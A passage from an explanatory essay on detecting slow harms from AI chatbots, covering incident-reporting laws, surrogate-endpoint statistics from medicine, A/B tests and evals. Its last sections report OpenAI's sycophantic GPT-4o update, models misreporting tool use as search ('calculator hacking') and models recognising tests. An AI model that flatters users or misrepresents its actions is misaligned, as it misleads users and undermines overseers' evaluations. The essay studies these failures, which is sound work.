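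**The EU's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models** fit chatbots better. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the July 2026 amendments did not postpone this duty. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which gives providers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for serious harm to health, expressly including mental health. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission has issued a matching form.

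A developer following the code might well report the second case, if it learned of the illness and suspected its model. The first case has no obvious victim, start date or chain of events to put on the form. The code allows approximate dates and asks for relevant patterns from monitoring, so a developer could describe a slow harm, but only once it recognised that an incident had occurred. The code also defines monitoring after release as ending when the model leaves the market. Signatories must keep incident records for at least five years and technical documentation for at least ten, but neither is a record of who used the model and how much.

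For systems it supervises, the AI Office can generally impose fines only within five years of an infringement, or of the end of a continuing one. A harm that takes six years to appear could therefore come to light too late for a fine.

**California's SB 53** is aimed at catastrophes. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that a catastrophic risk means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, crimes that an AI commits on its own, or loss of control. If a chatbot contributed to serious illness in 5,000 people, one at a time over three years, this would not be a reportable catastrophe, because no single incident would have harmed more than 50 people.

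The statute's other kinds of reportable incident include theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. None of these is likely to cover a slow harm either. Members of the public can also file reports with the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office only has to review those from developers.

**New York's RAISE Act**, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also focuses on catastrophic harm, so it would not cover a gradual loss of skill.

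None of these laws has yet produced useful figures. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymous, combined information, and the original reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The statute does not require the summary to include the number of users. Without that number, readers couldn't tell whether a rise from ten incidents to twenty meant that AI had become more dangerous or that more people had used it.

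### Why incident databases cannot give rates

Public databases have the same problem. The OECD's monitor finds incidents in news coverage, while the AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, most of which link to press reports. They typically record what happened, when, who was harmed and which company made the system. Like reports of vaccine side effects, these entries can reveal a new kind of harm but not its rate. The number of cases in a database is roughly

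reported cases = person-years of use × true rate × share of cases reported

Suppose people use a product for 100 million person-years in one year, the true rate of harm is one case per million person-years, and the press covers 5% of cases. The database gains five reports. The next year, use triples to 300 million person-years, the true rate halves, and the press, now interested in the subject, covers 10% of cases. The database gains fifteen reports, three times as many as the year before, even though the risk to each user has halved.

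To calculate the rate of harm, a researcher needs usage figures, split by model version and kind of use, and an estimate of the share of cases that are reported. Developers could publish the usage figures without revealing anything about individuals. Estimating the share reported requires searching some population, such as all the patients admitted to a group of hospitals, for cases whether or not the press covered them. Without that estimate, even perfect usage figures would give only the rate of harm reported in the news.

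Slow harms are the most likely to go unrecorded, because they give journalists little to report. A death makes the news on a particular day, but a two-year decline in a student's exam results does not. The OECD's entry on Chinese students appeared only after researchers had analysed thousands of them together. Press reports also tend to name a product but not its version, so they rarely show which model was involved.

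### Follow some users directly

A long-term study of volunteers, called a cohort study, can collect data that a registry lacks. Researchers could ask people which AI products they use, including rivals' products, interview those who never see a doctor, and give everyone the same unaided tests each year.

The rarer the harm, the more volunteers a cohort needs. If 1% of non-users and 1.5% of users would suffer the harm within three years, a study needs about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If 30% drop out, the study has to recruit about 11,000 per group. If the harm were twenty times rarer, with the same 50% increase among users, the study would need about 157,000 per group even with no dropouts. A cohort is therefore suitable for harms such as declining skills or common mental illnesses, but rare harms need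 a registry.

Recruitment should start before people begin using AI, so that researchers can first measure their skills and health. This is already difficult among adults and older students, but children who have not started using AI are one of the few large groups in which it is still possible.

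## Test whether raising the measure lowers the harm

The registry studies found that patients whose doctors detect more adenomas later develop fewer cancers. That finding is enough for a patient to choose a doctor, or for a clinic to decide whose work to inspect. But a clinic that sets a target for the adenoma detection rate (ADR) also assumes that raising a doctor's rate will prevent cancers, which may be false even if the finding is true.

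This has happened with cancer drugs. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes trials in which patients whose tumours shrank during treatment lived longer, but a treatment's effect on shrinkage was a very poor guide to its effect on survival. So a doctor could use shrinkage to judge a patient's outlook, but not to choose between treatments.

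### How a proxy can improve while more people die

After a heart attack, people with irregular heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die of heart disease. The US Food and Drug Administration approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed these irregular beats, as Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) recount in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*.

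The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested whether suppressing the irregular beats saved lives. It included only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had been shown to suppress, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is one extra death for about every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death that doctors had prescribed them to prevent, for reasons the investigators did not know.

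Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, "surrogate" being the medical word for a proxy. Let Z be the intervention, S the proxy and T the true outcome, with higher values better for both S and T. In the notation of *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), adapted to these letters, the paradox occurs when

ACE(Z → S) > 0 and ACE(S → T) > 0, but ACE(Z → T) < 0

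where ACE is the average causal effect of one thing on another. An invented drug shows how this can happen. It reduces the share of patients with irregular beats from 40% to 10%, but it also adds four percentage points to everyone's risk of death by some other route.

| | Patients with irregular beats | Death rate with irregular beats | Death rate without | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
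| No drug | 40% | 10% | 2% | 52 |
| Drug, as the proxy predicts | 10% | 10% | 2% | 28 |
| Drug, actual result | 10% | 14% | 6% | 68 |

Patients with irregular beats die at a higher rate whether or not they take the drug, so a study of the correlation would not detect any harm from the drug. Suppressing the beats could lower the death rate by at most 2.4 points, so the drug does more harm than good if it adds more risk than that.

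A side effect is only one cause of the paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the statistician VanderWeele proposed for judging the risk of it. The first is whether the intervention might harm people by a route that bypasses the proxy, as the invented drug does.

The second is whether the proxy and the outcome correlate only because something else causes both. Conscientious students presumably do well in both homework and exams, but software that writes the homework can raise homework scores without making students more conscientious. After the Chinese students described earlier started using AI, their homework scores rose and their exam scores fell.

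VanderWeele's last question is whether the intervention changes the proxy in one group of people while the proxy matters in another. Suppose a doctor adopts a new technique and examines 1,000 patients. He finds harmless adenomas in 200 people in whom he would previously have found none, but in 50 others he now misses their only adenoma, which is dangerous. His ADR rises by 15 points and more of his patients get cancer, even though finding an adenoma never harmed any of them.

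*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Better values of the proxy must go with better outcomes. The intervention must shift the whole distribution of the proxy in the right direction, not just its average. And among people with the same proxy value, those who received the intervention must do at least as well as those who did not. The invented drug meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because 14% of patients with irregular beats die with the drug, compared with 10% without it. Researchers can't check the third condition until some patients have died.

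### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict rule for when one measure may replace another. A test for whether an intervention affects the proxy must also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. Writing f(T | Z) for the distribution of T among people with a given value of Z, the rule is

f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

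Checking this directly would take a large number of experiments, so statisticians use four criteria instead. Here they are with a programme that gives doctors feedback as the intervention, the ADR as the proxy and cancer as the true outcome:

1. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S). The intervention changes the proxy, so feedback changes doctors' ADRs.
2. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T). The intervention changes the true outcome, so feedback changes how many patients get cancer.
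3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T). The proxy predicts the true outcome, so patients of doctors with different ADRs have different cancer rates.
4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S). Once the proxy is known, the intervention adds no information about the outcome. Patients of two doctors with the same ADR have the same risk, whether or not the doctors received feedback.

Any sensible proxy meets the third criterion, the one registry studies test. The fourth is harder to meet because the whole effect of the intervention must pass through the proxy.

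The second criterion is awkward in practice because nobody needs a proxy to evaluate an intervention that a trial has already shown to change the true outcome. Buyse and colleagues applied the criteria to two large trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, using the time until the cancer progressed as the proxy for survival. The proxy failed the second criterion because the effect on survival was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.079).

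The fourth criterion has the opposite problem, since it asks researchers to prove that no effect remains, and a small trial may simply fail to detect one. An alternative is to estimate the proportion of the effect that the proxy explains:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect remaining after adjustment for the proxy / total effect)

If a drug extends life by ten weeks and two of those weeks remain after adjusting for the proxy, the proxy explains 80% of the effect. In the ovarian cancer trials, the remaining effect was in the opposite direction from the total effect, so the "proportion" explained was 134%, with a confidence interval from 73% to 195%.

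Even a proxy that meets all four criteria may not cause the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the statistical model behind the criteria leaves out common causes of the proxy and the outcome. Adjusting for a proxy in the analysis is not the same as controlling it in an experiment.

Prentice also stressed that a proxy is valid only for particular interventions. How much people smoke could stand in for lung cancer when comparing education programmes, but not when comparing drugs meant to prevent the disease. Similarly, evidence that feedback raises the ADR and prevents cancer would not automatically apply to software that marks growths on the screen.

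His longest example, on breast screening, shows how much the proxy's exact definition matters. Researchers wanted to compare mammography programmes by counting advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. Their definition of "advanced" had to meet two conflicting requirements. It had to be broad enough that women whose cancers fell outside it had almost no risk of dying, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancers had the same risk whether or not they had been attending screening.

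Prentice described himself as "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. He cited a large trial in which people reduced their blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but heart deaths did not fall as expected. He suggested that the benefit of reducing a risk may take a long time to appear and may never make up for the earlier exposure.

### Compare effects across many trials

A single trial provides one effect on the proxy and one effect on the outcome, which is not enough to see whether the two move together. Buyse and colleagues therefore proposed combining many trials. For each trial i, researchers fit two equations:

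S = a constant + αᵢ × Z + error

T = a constant + βᵢ × Z + error

Here αᵢ is the intervention's effect on the proxy and βᵢ its effect on the true outcome. Each trial becomes one point on a graph, with αᵢ on the horizontal axis and βᵢ on the vertical one, and the researchers fit a line through the points. In the simplest version, the share of the variance in the outcome effects that the line explains is

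R² = covariance(α, β)² / (variance(α) × variance(β))

An R² of 1 means the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and 0 means it predicts nothing. A value close to 1 is evidence of trial-level surrogacy. Buyse and colleagues also calculate a separate R² for individuals, which measures whether patients who do well on the proxy later do well on the outcome. Tumour shrinkage did well on an individual-level measure but badly across trials.

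For the ovarian cancer data, the trial-level R² was 0.94, although the same proxy had failed Prentice's test. There were only four trials, so the analysis treated each hospital in the two larger ones as a separate trial, which gave 50 points. All 50 compared the same two drug combinations, so the high R² is weak evidence about other treatments. The proxy also saved little time, because most patients died within a year of their cancer progressing.

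The other example was a trial of a drug for an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. The proxy was the change in a patient's eyesight after six months, and the true outcome was the change after twelve. The R² was 0.69 across 36 treatment centres and 0.48 for individual patients. Buyse and colleagues judged both too low. Each centre had only 2 to 18 patients, so some of the scatter was probably noise. Still, a company that measures how its users are doing after six months should not assume that the result will predict how they are doing after a year.

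It is hard to know how high R² needs to be. *Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a more practical number, the smallest effect on the proxy that predicts any effect on the true outcome. Researchers find it by drawing 95% prediction limits around the fitted line and seeing where the limits exclude zero benefit.

In 2008, Buyse and colleagues applied this to ten trials of treatments for early bowel cancer, with 10,255 patients. The proxy was the time until the cancer returned or the patient died, and the true outcome was the time until death. The fitted line was

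log(hazard ratio for death) = 0.02 + 0.97 × log(hazard ratio for the proxy)

A treatment with a hazard ratio of 0.80 on the proxy has a predicted hazard ratio for death of about 0.82. The threshold was 0.93, so a treatment with a hazard ratio of 0.97 on the proxy might have no effect on survival, or a harmful one. Because a new trial's estimate is uncertain, its whole confidence interval should lie below 0.93. The correlation between the two effects was 0.94 (an R² of 0.88), but some of that agreement arises because deaths count towards both measures.

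The results for advanced bowel cancer were more fragile. Across ten trials with 3,089 patients, the correlation between treatment effects on progression and on survival was 0.99. One trial of 150 patients had found an extremely large benefit on both. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.74, the R² fell from 0.98 to 0.55, and the threshold hazard ratio moved from 0.86 to 0.77. The investigators found no fault in the trial that justified excluding it. They concluded that a convincing validation needs several treatments whose effects really differ, and warned that the relationship might not hold for newer drugs that work differently.

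### Polish doctors who raised their detection rates

The same graph for colonoscopy would need a set of randomised trials of different ways to raise the ADR. *Assessment of the impact of power business intelligence on adenoma detection rate* mentions feedback, training, second observers, imaging techniques and devices attached to the colonoscope. The difficulty is that each trial would have to be large.

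If an intervention raised doctors' ADRs by ten percentage points and this reduced cancers by 26%, as the comparison between doctors implies, a trial would need about 340 cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. At the cancer rate in the later American study (2.6 per 10,000 person-years), that would require 1.5 million person-years, or 150,000 patients followed for a decade. The trial would need to be larger still to account for the similarity of patients who share a doctor.

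*Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer*, the 2017 Polish study, comes closest to such a test. It covered 146,860 screening colonoscopies that 294 doctors performed between 2004 and 2008. The national programme gave the doctors annual feedback with benchmarks. The researchers divided the annual adenoma detection rates (ADRs) into quintiles, with boundaries at 11.2%, 15.1%, 19.2% and 24.6%, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Doctors counted as improved if their ADR rose by at least one quintile or stayed in the top one, and 219 of the 294 (74.5%) met this definition.

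Over 895,916 person-years, the cancer registry recorded 168 post-colonoscopy cancers and 44 deaths from them.

| Doctor's record, compared with no improvement | Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any improvement, including staying in the top fifth | Cancer | 0.63 (0.45 to 0.88) |
| Any improvement, including staying in the top fifth | Death from cancer | 0.50 (0.27 to 0.95) |
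| Reached the top fifth | Cancer | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.63) |
| Stayed in the top fifth | Cancer | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.56) |

MDedge's *Improved adenoma detection rate found protective against interval cancers, death* reports that the rate fell from 2.5 cancers per 10,000 person-years to 0.7 when doctors reached the top fifth and to 0.45 when they were there throughout. The fall to 0.7 means one fewer cancer for every 550 patients followed for ten years. The confidence intervals for the two lowest hazard ratios are so wide that the ratios are probably based on about six and three cancers.

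Feedback might have caused other harms, for example if doctors who removed more growths also perforated the bowel more often. *Does Increased Adenoma Detection Reduce the Risk of Colorectal Cancer* (Dilly and Kahi, 2019) reports that the perforation rate was 0.02% among both improvers and non-improvers.

MDedge quotes the investigators as saying their findings "prove the causal relationship" between the ADR and cancer. That overstates the evidence, because nobody assigned doctors at random to improve. A doctor who responded to feedback by looking harder may also have started to remove growths more completely, or may have been more conscientious from the start. The analysis adjusted for patients' age, sex and family history, but the study had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the colonoscope. It also had no group of doctors without feedback, so it cannot show that feedback raised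 the rates.

Another problem is that doctors who were excellent throughout counted as improved, so the hazard ratio of 0.63 partly compares good doctors with worse ones, which earlier studies had already done. A doctor who went from 11% to 12% could also count as improved, while one who stayed at 24% did not.

Some doctors also moved up a group by chance. The doctors averaged about 500 examinations each over the whole period. A doctor with a true ADR of 15% who did 100 in a year would have a standard error of 3.6 points, nearly the width of one of the middle fifths. Healio's *Increased adenoma detection rate linked to lower CRC, death risk* (2017) notes that the investigators acknowledged the small annual numbers. As in the registry studies, such noise is more likely to hide a real benefit than to create a false one.

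A before-and-after comparison at an American centre provides some support. In 2010 the centre began a quality programme that included better bowel preparation, timed withdrawals, report cards and corrective sessions. Post-colonoscopy cancers then fell by 47% across all its gastroenterologists, according to ASGE's *Improving ADR Shown Again to Save Lives*. M3 India's *Association between improved adenoma detection rate and interval colorectal cancer rates* (2020) gives the rates as 0.15% of colonoscopies before and 0.08% after, based on 193,939 colonoscopies and 186 cancers. Comparing the whole group avoids the question of which doctors chose to improve. But anything else that changed around 2010 could have contributed, and the programme changed several things at once.

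These studies, together with the fact that a removed adenoma cannot become a cancer, make a reasonable case for an ADR target that doctors meet by looking more carefully. A September 2026 review, *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic*, still rightly describes the link between improvement in ADR and fewer cancers as an association.

AI developers can run the missing experiment more easily than hospitals can. A service with several million users can randomly give some of them an assistant that offers hints instead of finished answers, and reach 1.5 million person-years within months. Developers would still need to follow users for two years to detect a harm that takes that long to appear.

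### Predict the late outcome from several early measures

If no single early measure captures everything an intervention does, a combination might. Athey and colleagues developed this idea into the surrogate index, which predicts the late outcome from several early ones. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) mentions one of the original applications, in which researchers estimated the long-term effects of a Californian job-training programme from people's employment and earnings soon after it.

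The method needs two sets of data. The first is a historical one that contains both the early measures and the late outcome, from which researchers learn the index:

index = E[T | S, X]

The index is the average late outcome among people with given early measures S and background characteristics X. The researchers calculate it for everyone in a second dataset, from an experiment in which only the early measures are available so far. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the experiment's two groups.

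Suppose past records show that a student's exam score two years later is, on average,

20 + 0.5 × quiz score + 2 × weekly hours of unaided practice

In an experiment, an AI tutor raises quiz scores by 4 points and reduces practice by 1.5 hours a week. The quiz alone would predict a 2-point gain on the exam. The index predicts a 1-point loss (0.5 × 4 − 2 × 1.5 = −1).

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked an index against the revenue that customers had brought in after 18 months. From the second month on, the effects the index predicted were indistinguishable from the real ones. Decisions based directly on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the status quo. Revenue is a favourable case, because a company records all of it and early revenue is part of the total, whereas a student's loss of skill may not show up in the early data.

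*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method. One is that no unmeasured factor influences both who receives the intervention and how they fare, which random assignment ensures. Another is that the intervention is unrelated to the late outcome among people with the same early measures and background characteristics. This is Prentice's fourth criterion applied to a group of measures. If the tutor also makes students give up sooner on hard problems, and this lowers their exam scores by 3 points, the true effect is a loss of 4 points, but the index still predicts a loss of 1.

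The remaining assumption, comparability, is that the early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data. AI is likely to make this assumption false. The students in the historical records earned their quiz scores without an AI tutor, and a score of 70 may reflect less understanding when a student has had one.

Adding more early measures makes it less likely that an effect bypasses them all, but it does not remove the influence of hidden common causes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that these causes can make an index overestimate long-term benefits and can even produce the surrogate paradox. If half the link between quizzes and exams reflects motivation, which the tutor doesn't change, then each quiz point gained adds 0.25 exam points instead of 0.5. Students would then lose 2 points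 from using the tutor, even without its effect on persistence.

Researchers now also use AI models to make the predictions. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that predicts heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Even if its predictions are accurate, the model can be used to evaluate a drug only if the way the drug changes the risk also shows up in the recordings. Testing this requires observing real outcomes. Similarly, a model that predicts from chat logs which users will lose skills might still give a wrong estimate of a new feature's effect, if the feature harms skills in ways that don't show up in the logs.

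A small sample of real outcomes can correct such errors. In its basic form, the method that Ji and colleagues build on is

corrected average = average prediction for everyone + average of (actual − predicted) in the sample

Suppose a model predicts that 3% of 100,000 users will suffer a harm. If it also predicts 3% for a random sample of 2,000 of them, but 4.5% of the sample are harmed, the corrected estimate for all 100,000 is 4.5%. To evaluate a feature, researchers would need one such sample of users who have it and another of users who don't, because the model's error may differ between the two groups. This method saves a lot of money when the outcome is expensive to measure, but researchers still have to wait for the sample's outcomes when the harm appears late.

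## Compare early measures of AI and online products with later results

Online platforms have kept some experiments running long enough to compare early results with later ones. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a changed version of its product and compares them with users who keep the old one. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users each run at least 10,000 such experiments a year. Most last between three days and three months, and the companies use them to predict a change's longer-term effects.

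*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities concluded about these predictions at a day-long workshop.

### Early results usually point the right way

The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and long run. Researchers at Netflix reviewed 200 tests and found that in 95% of them, the launch decision would have been the same at two weeks as at two months. Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

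The size of an effect changes more often. At Pinterest, a new badging feature raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

These results probably make early measures look better than they are. Two weeks is about a quarter of two months, so the later result can include the early data. Platforms also tend to stop tests with very bad early results, which leaves little evidence on whether those results would have lasted. The 95% figure does not measure the damage the wrong decisions in the other ten tests would have done.

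Reversals are more common when a change affects pricing or content quality, or monetises a game heavily. Pressing players to spend money may raise a game's revenue at first but later drive them away.

The clearest example involving content comes from Facebook, which randomly chose some users and removed several quality filters from the system that ranked the posts they saw. The filters that mattered most were those against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than other users. A company that ended the test after a month would have concluded that weaker filtering was good for business.

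YouTube saw the reverse when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

An experiment suggests one reason for such reversals. Bing deliberately made its search results worse, and users responded by putting more effort into rewording their searches. They lost confidence and came back less often only gradually. Similarly, a chatbot that needs three attempts to answer a question could receive more messages than one that answers correctly the first time.

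All of these outcomes are commercial, and most appeared within months. The two-year Facebook result shows that people used the product less, but not whether it had harmed them. If a chatbot made some users dependent on it, their activity could stay high for years, and they would count as successes on the company's long-term measure.

Prentice's warning that a proxy is valid only for particular interventions also applies online. According to the experts, a measure that predicts the results of notification experiments may mislead when a company changes how it ranks posts. They concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments are very useful for checking an early measure.

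### When an eval can replace a live test

An eval is faster than even a short A/B test because it needs no users. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) works out when a company can safely release a change to an AI product based on its eval result, without a live test. This is difficult partly because people call an eval "valid" for four different reasons.

| Kind of validity | What it means | Typical evidence |
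|---|---|---|
| Output-level | The eval grades single answers correctly | An AI judge agrees with human graders |
| Cross-system | The eval ranks different models correctly | Benchmark scores match people's preferences |
| Unit-level | Within one experiment, the score accounts for the effect on each user's outcome | The score and the outcome for the same users |
| Trial-level | Across many product changes, the effect on the eval predicts the effect on the outcome | Past changes with both results |

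Companies usually collect the first two kinds of evidence, but the decision to release a change depends on trial-level validity, which Buyse and colleagues looked for in cancer trials. Schultzberg proves that an eval can have perfect unit-level validity and no trial-level validity, or the reverse.

With enough past changes, a company can estimate how likely a new change is to make the product worse, given its eval result. It then chooses the largest risk of error it will accept, α, and applies this rule:

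- Ship the change if P(true effect on users ≤ 0 | eval result) ≤ α.
- Kill the change if P(true effect on users > 0 | eval result) ≤ α.
- Otherwise, run an A/B test.

Schultzberg's invented example is an AI agent that answers customer support questions. The eval measures the share of replies that resolve the problem correctly. The true outcome is the share of customers who need neither a human nor a second contact within a week. In the example, the eval explains 60% of the variation in the true effects of past changes, and the company accepts a 10% risk of error.

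On these numbers, the company should ship a change that raises the eval score by at least 2.94 percentage points, drop one that lowers it by at least 3.02, and run a live test on everything in between. The chance that a change does nothing or does harm is 33% after a 1-point gain on the eval and 4% after a 4-point gain. Under this rule, the company would ship 14% of changes and drop 6%, so four out of five would still need a live test even though the eval is fairly good.

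The example also assumes that the company knows the relationship exactly. In simulations with a 5% limit, Schultzberg instead estimated the relationship from past changes. The resulting rule exceeded the limit 20% of the time with 100 past changes and 6% of the time with 400. For a slow harm, a developer would need a similar number of comparable changes whose late outcomes were already known.

### How noise and bias distort the comparison

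Past records can make a good eval look useless because both the eval results and the A/B test results contain random error. The share of variation that the company observes is

observed share = reliability of eval × reliability of outcome × true share

where reliability is the variance of the true effects divided by the total variance, including noise. In the support example, the true effects on the eval have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. For the outcome, the two variances are equal, which gives 0.5. The company would therefore observe 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and might discard an eval that actually explains 60% of the variation.

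A company that knows how large the noise is can subtract it. Schultzberg simulated 200 past changes with a true share of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation. Uncorrected estimates of the share were 0.37 too low on average, while corrected ones were 0.03 too high. But a single corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17.

Noise would be a bigger problem for rare harms. If only a tenth of the variation in measured harm were real, the observed share in the support example would be 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.048, which would be easy to mistake for no relationship.

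Subtracting noise does not correct a grader's bias. Suppose an update raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. An AI judge recognises 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, because it is biased against the new style. It also wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from both versions. The measured score then falls from 58.55% to 58.3%, even though the answers improved. Adding test questions would make the company more confident in the wrong result. The company could find the problem by having people grade a sample of answers from both versions.

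Combining different kinds of changes can create the opposite error. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes and the eval doesn't predict the outcome within either one. But one group has higher average effects on both the eval and the outcome, so the eval appears to explain 81% of the variation in the outcome when the groups are pooled. This is a serious problem for benchmarks validated on very different models. Such a benchmark may correctly rank a weak model below a strong one but be no help in predicting whether the next small update will be an improvement.

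Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines on its readers. An AI model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and Schultzberg compared the ratings with clicks across 183 headline changes. After correction for noise, the ratings explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effects on clicks. Under the rule, a headline could skip live testing only if its rating rose by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline needed a live test.

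Both measurements in that comparison were fairly precise, so noise does not explain the result. But the eval measured clarity while the outcome was clicks, and a vague headline can attract more clicks than a clear one. The result is a good example of how the rule prevents reliance on a poor proxy, but it is weak evidence against evals that measure something closer to the outcome.

Even an eval that passes this check can later stop working without anyone noticing. Once the support company ships changes with large eval gains without A/B testing them, it learns the true effects of only the changes in the middle range. If large gains stopped helping customers, the results of the remaining A/B tests could look the same as before, and Schultzberg proves that no analysis of those results can rule this out. The company can check for this with an audit experiment, which tests a random selection of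 the changes it would otherwise have shipped untested.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update had passed its evaluations and A/B tests, but it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released a sycophantic model update. Its evals of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the evals used for the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, while the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of the users' approval, despite the testers' concerns.

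The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were a poor check partly because they tracked the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update used in a new training reward. A model trained to win approval will tend to score well on approval whether or not it is good for the user. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

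OpenAI had also tested each change in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial, but the combination may have made the model sycophantic.

The episode is good evidence that users' early approval can be misleading. It is weaker evidence about delayed harm, because the behaviour was obvious within days and OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many users it hurt. A subtler fault could have passed the same tests and remained in the product for months. OpenAI said it would add evaluations for sycophancy and would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests looked good.

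### Predicting misbehaviour before release

OpenAI later tested how well it could predict a model's misbehaviour in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the reply to a randomly chosen message and everything after it, and had the new model write that reply. An AI grader then counted how often the new model misbehaved. After the release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the two rates.

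They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. They fixed their predictions of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for the newest model, GPT-5.4, before looking at the rates in real use, although they used a method that had been improved after the model's release. The predictions for earlier models were retrospective.

The older method used prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the older method did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company was using those older tests in its launch decisions.

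The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. Many rates hardly change from one model to the next, so Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model.

| Change in the real rate | Kinds of misbehaviour | Simulation closer than assuming no change |
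|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 11 | 8 |
| By less than that | 9 | 3 |

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming no change. It was more useful for the larger changes, which matter most for safety, but a developer can't know before release which rates will change.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real service, which they expect they can reduce. In a retrospective check, the simulation would have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

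The simulation also makes tests harder for models to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but nearly 100% of traditional evals. Outsiders can use the method without OpenAI's private data, though less accurately. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

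OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

Agreement between the predicted and observed rates also doesn't prove that either is correct, because the same AI grader produced both. If the grader misses some kind of manipulation before release, it will miss it after release too. Like conversation logs, the method covers only what a model writes, not what happens to the user afterwards.

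### What novices could do in a real laboratory

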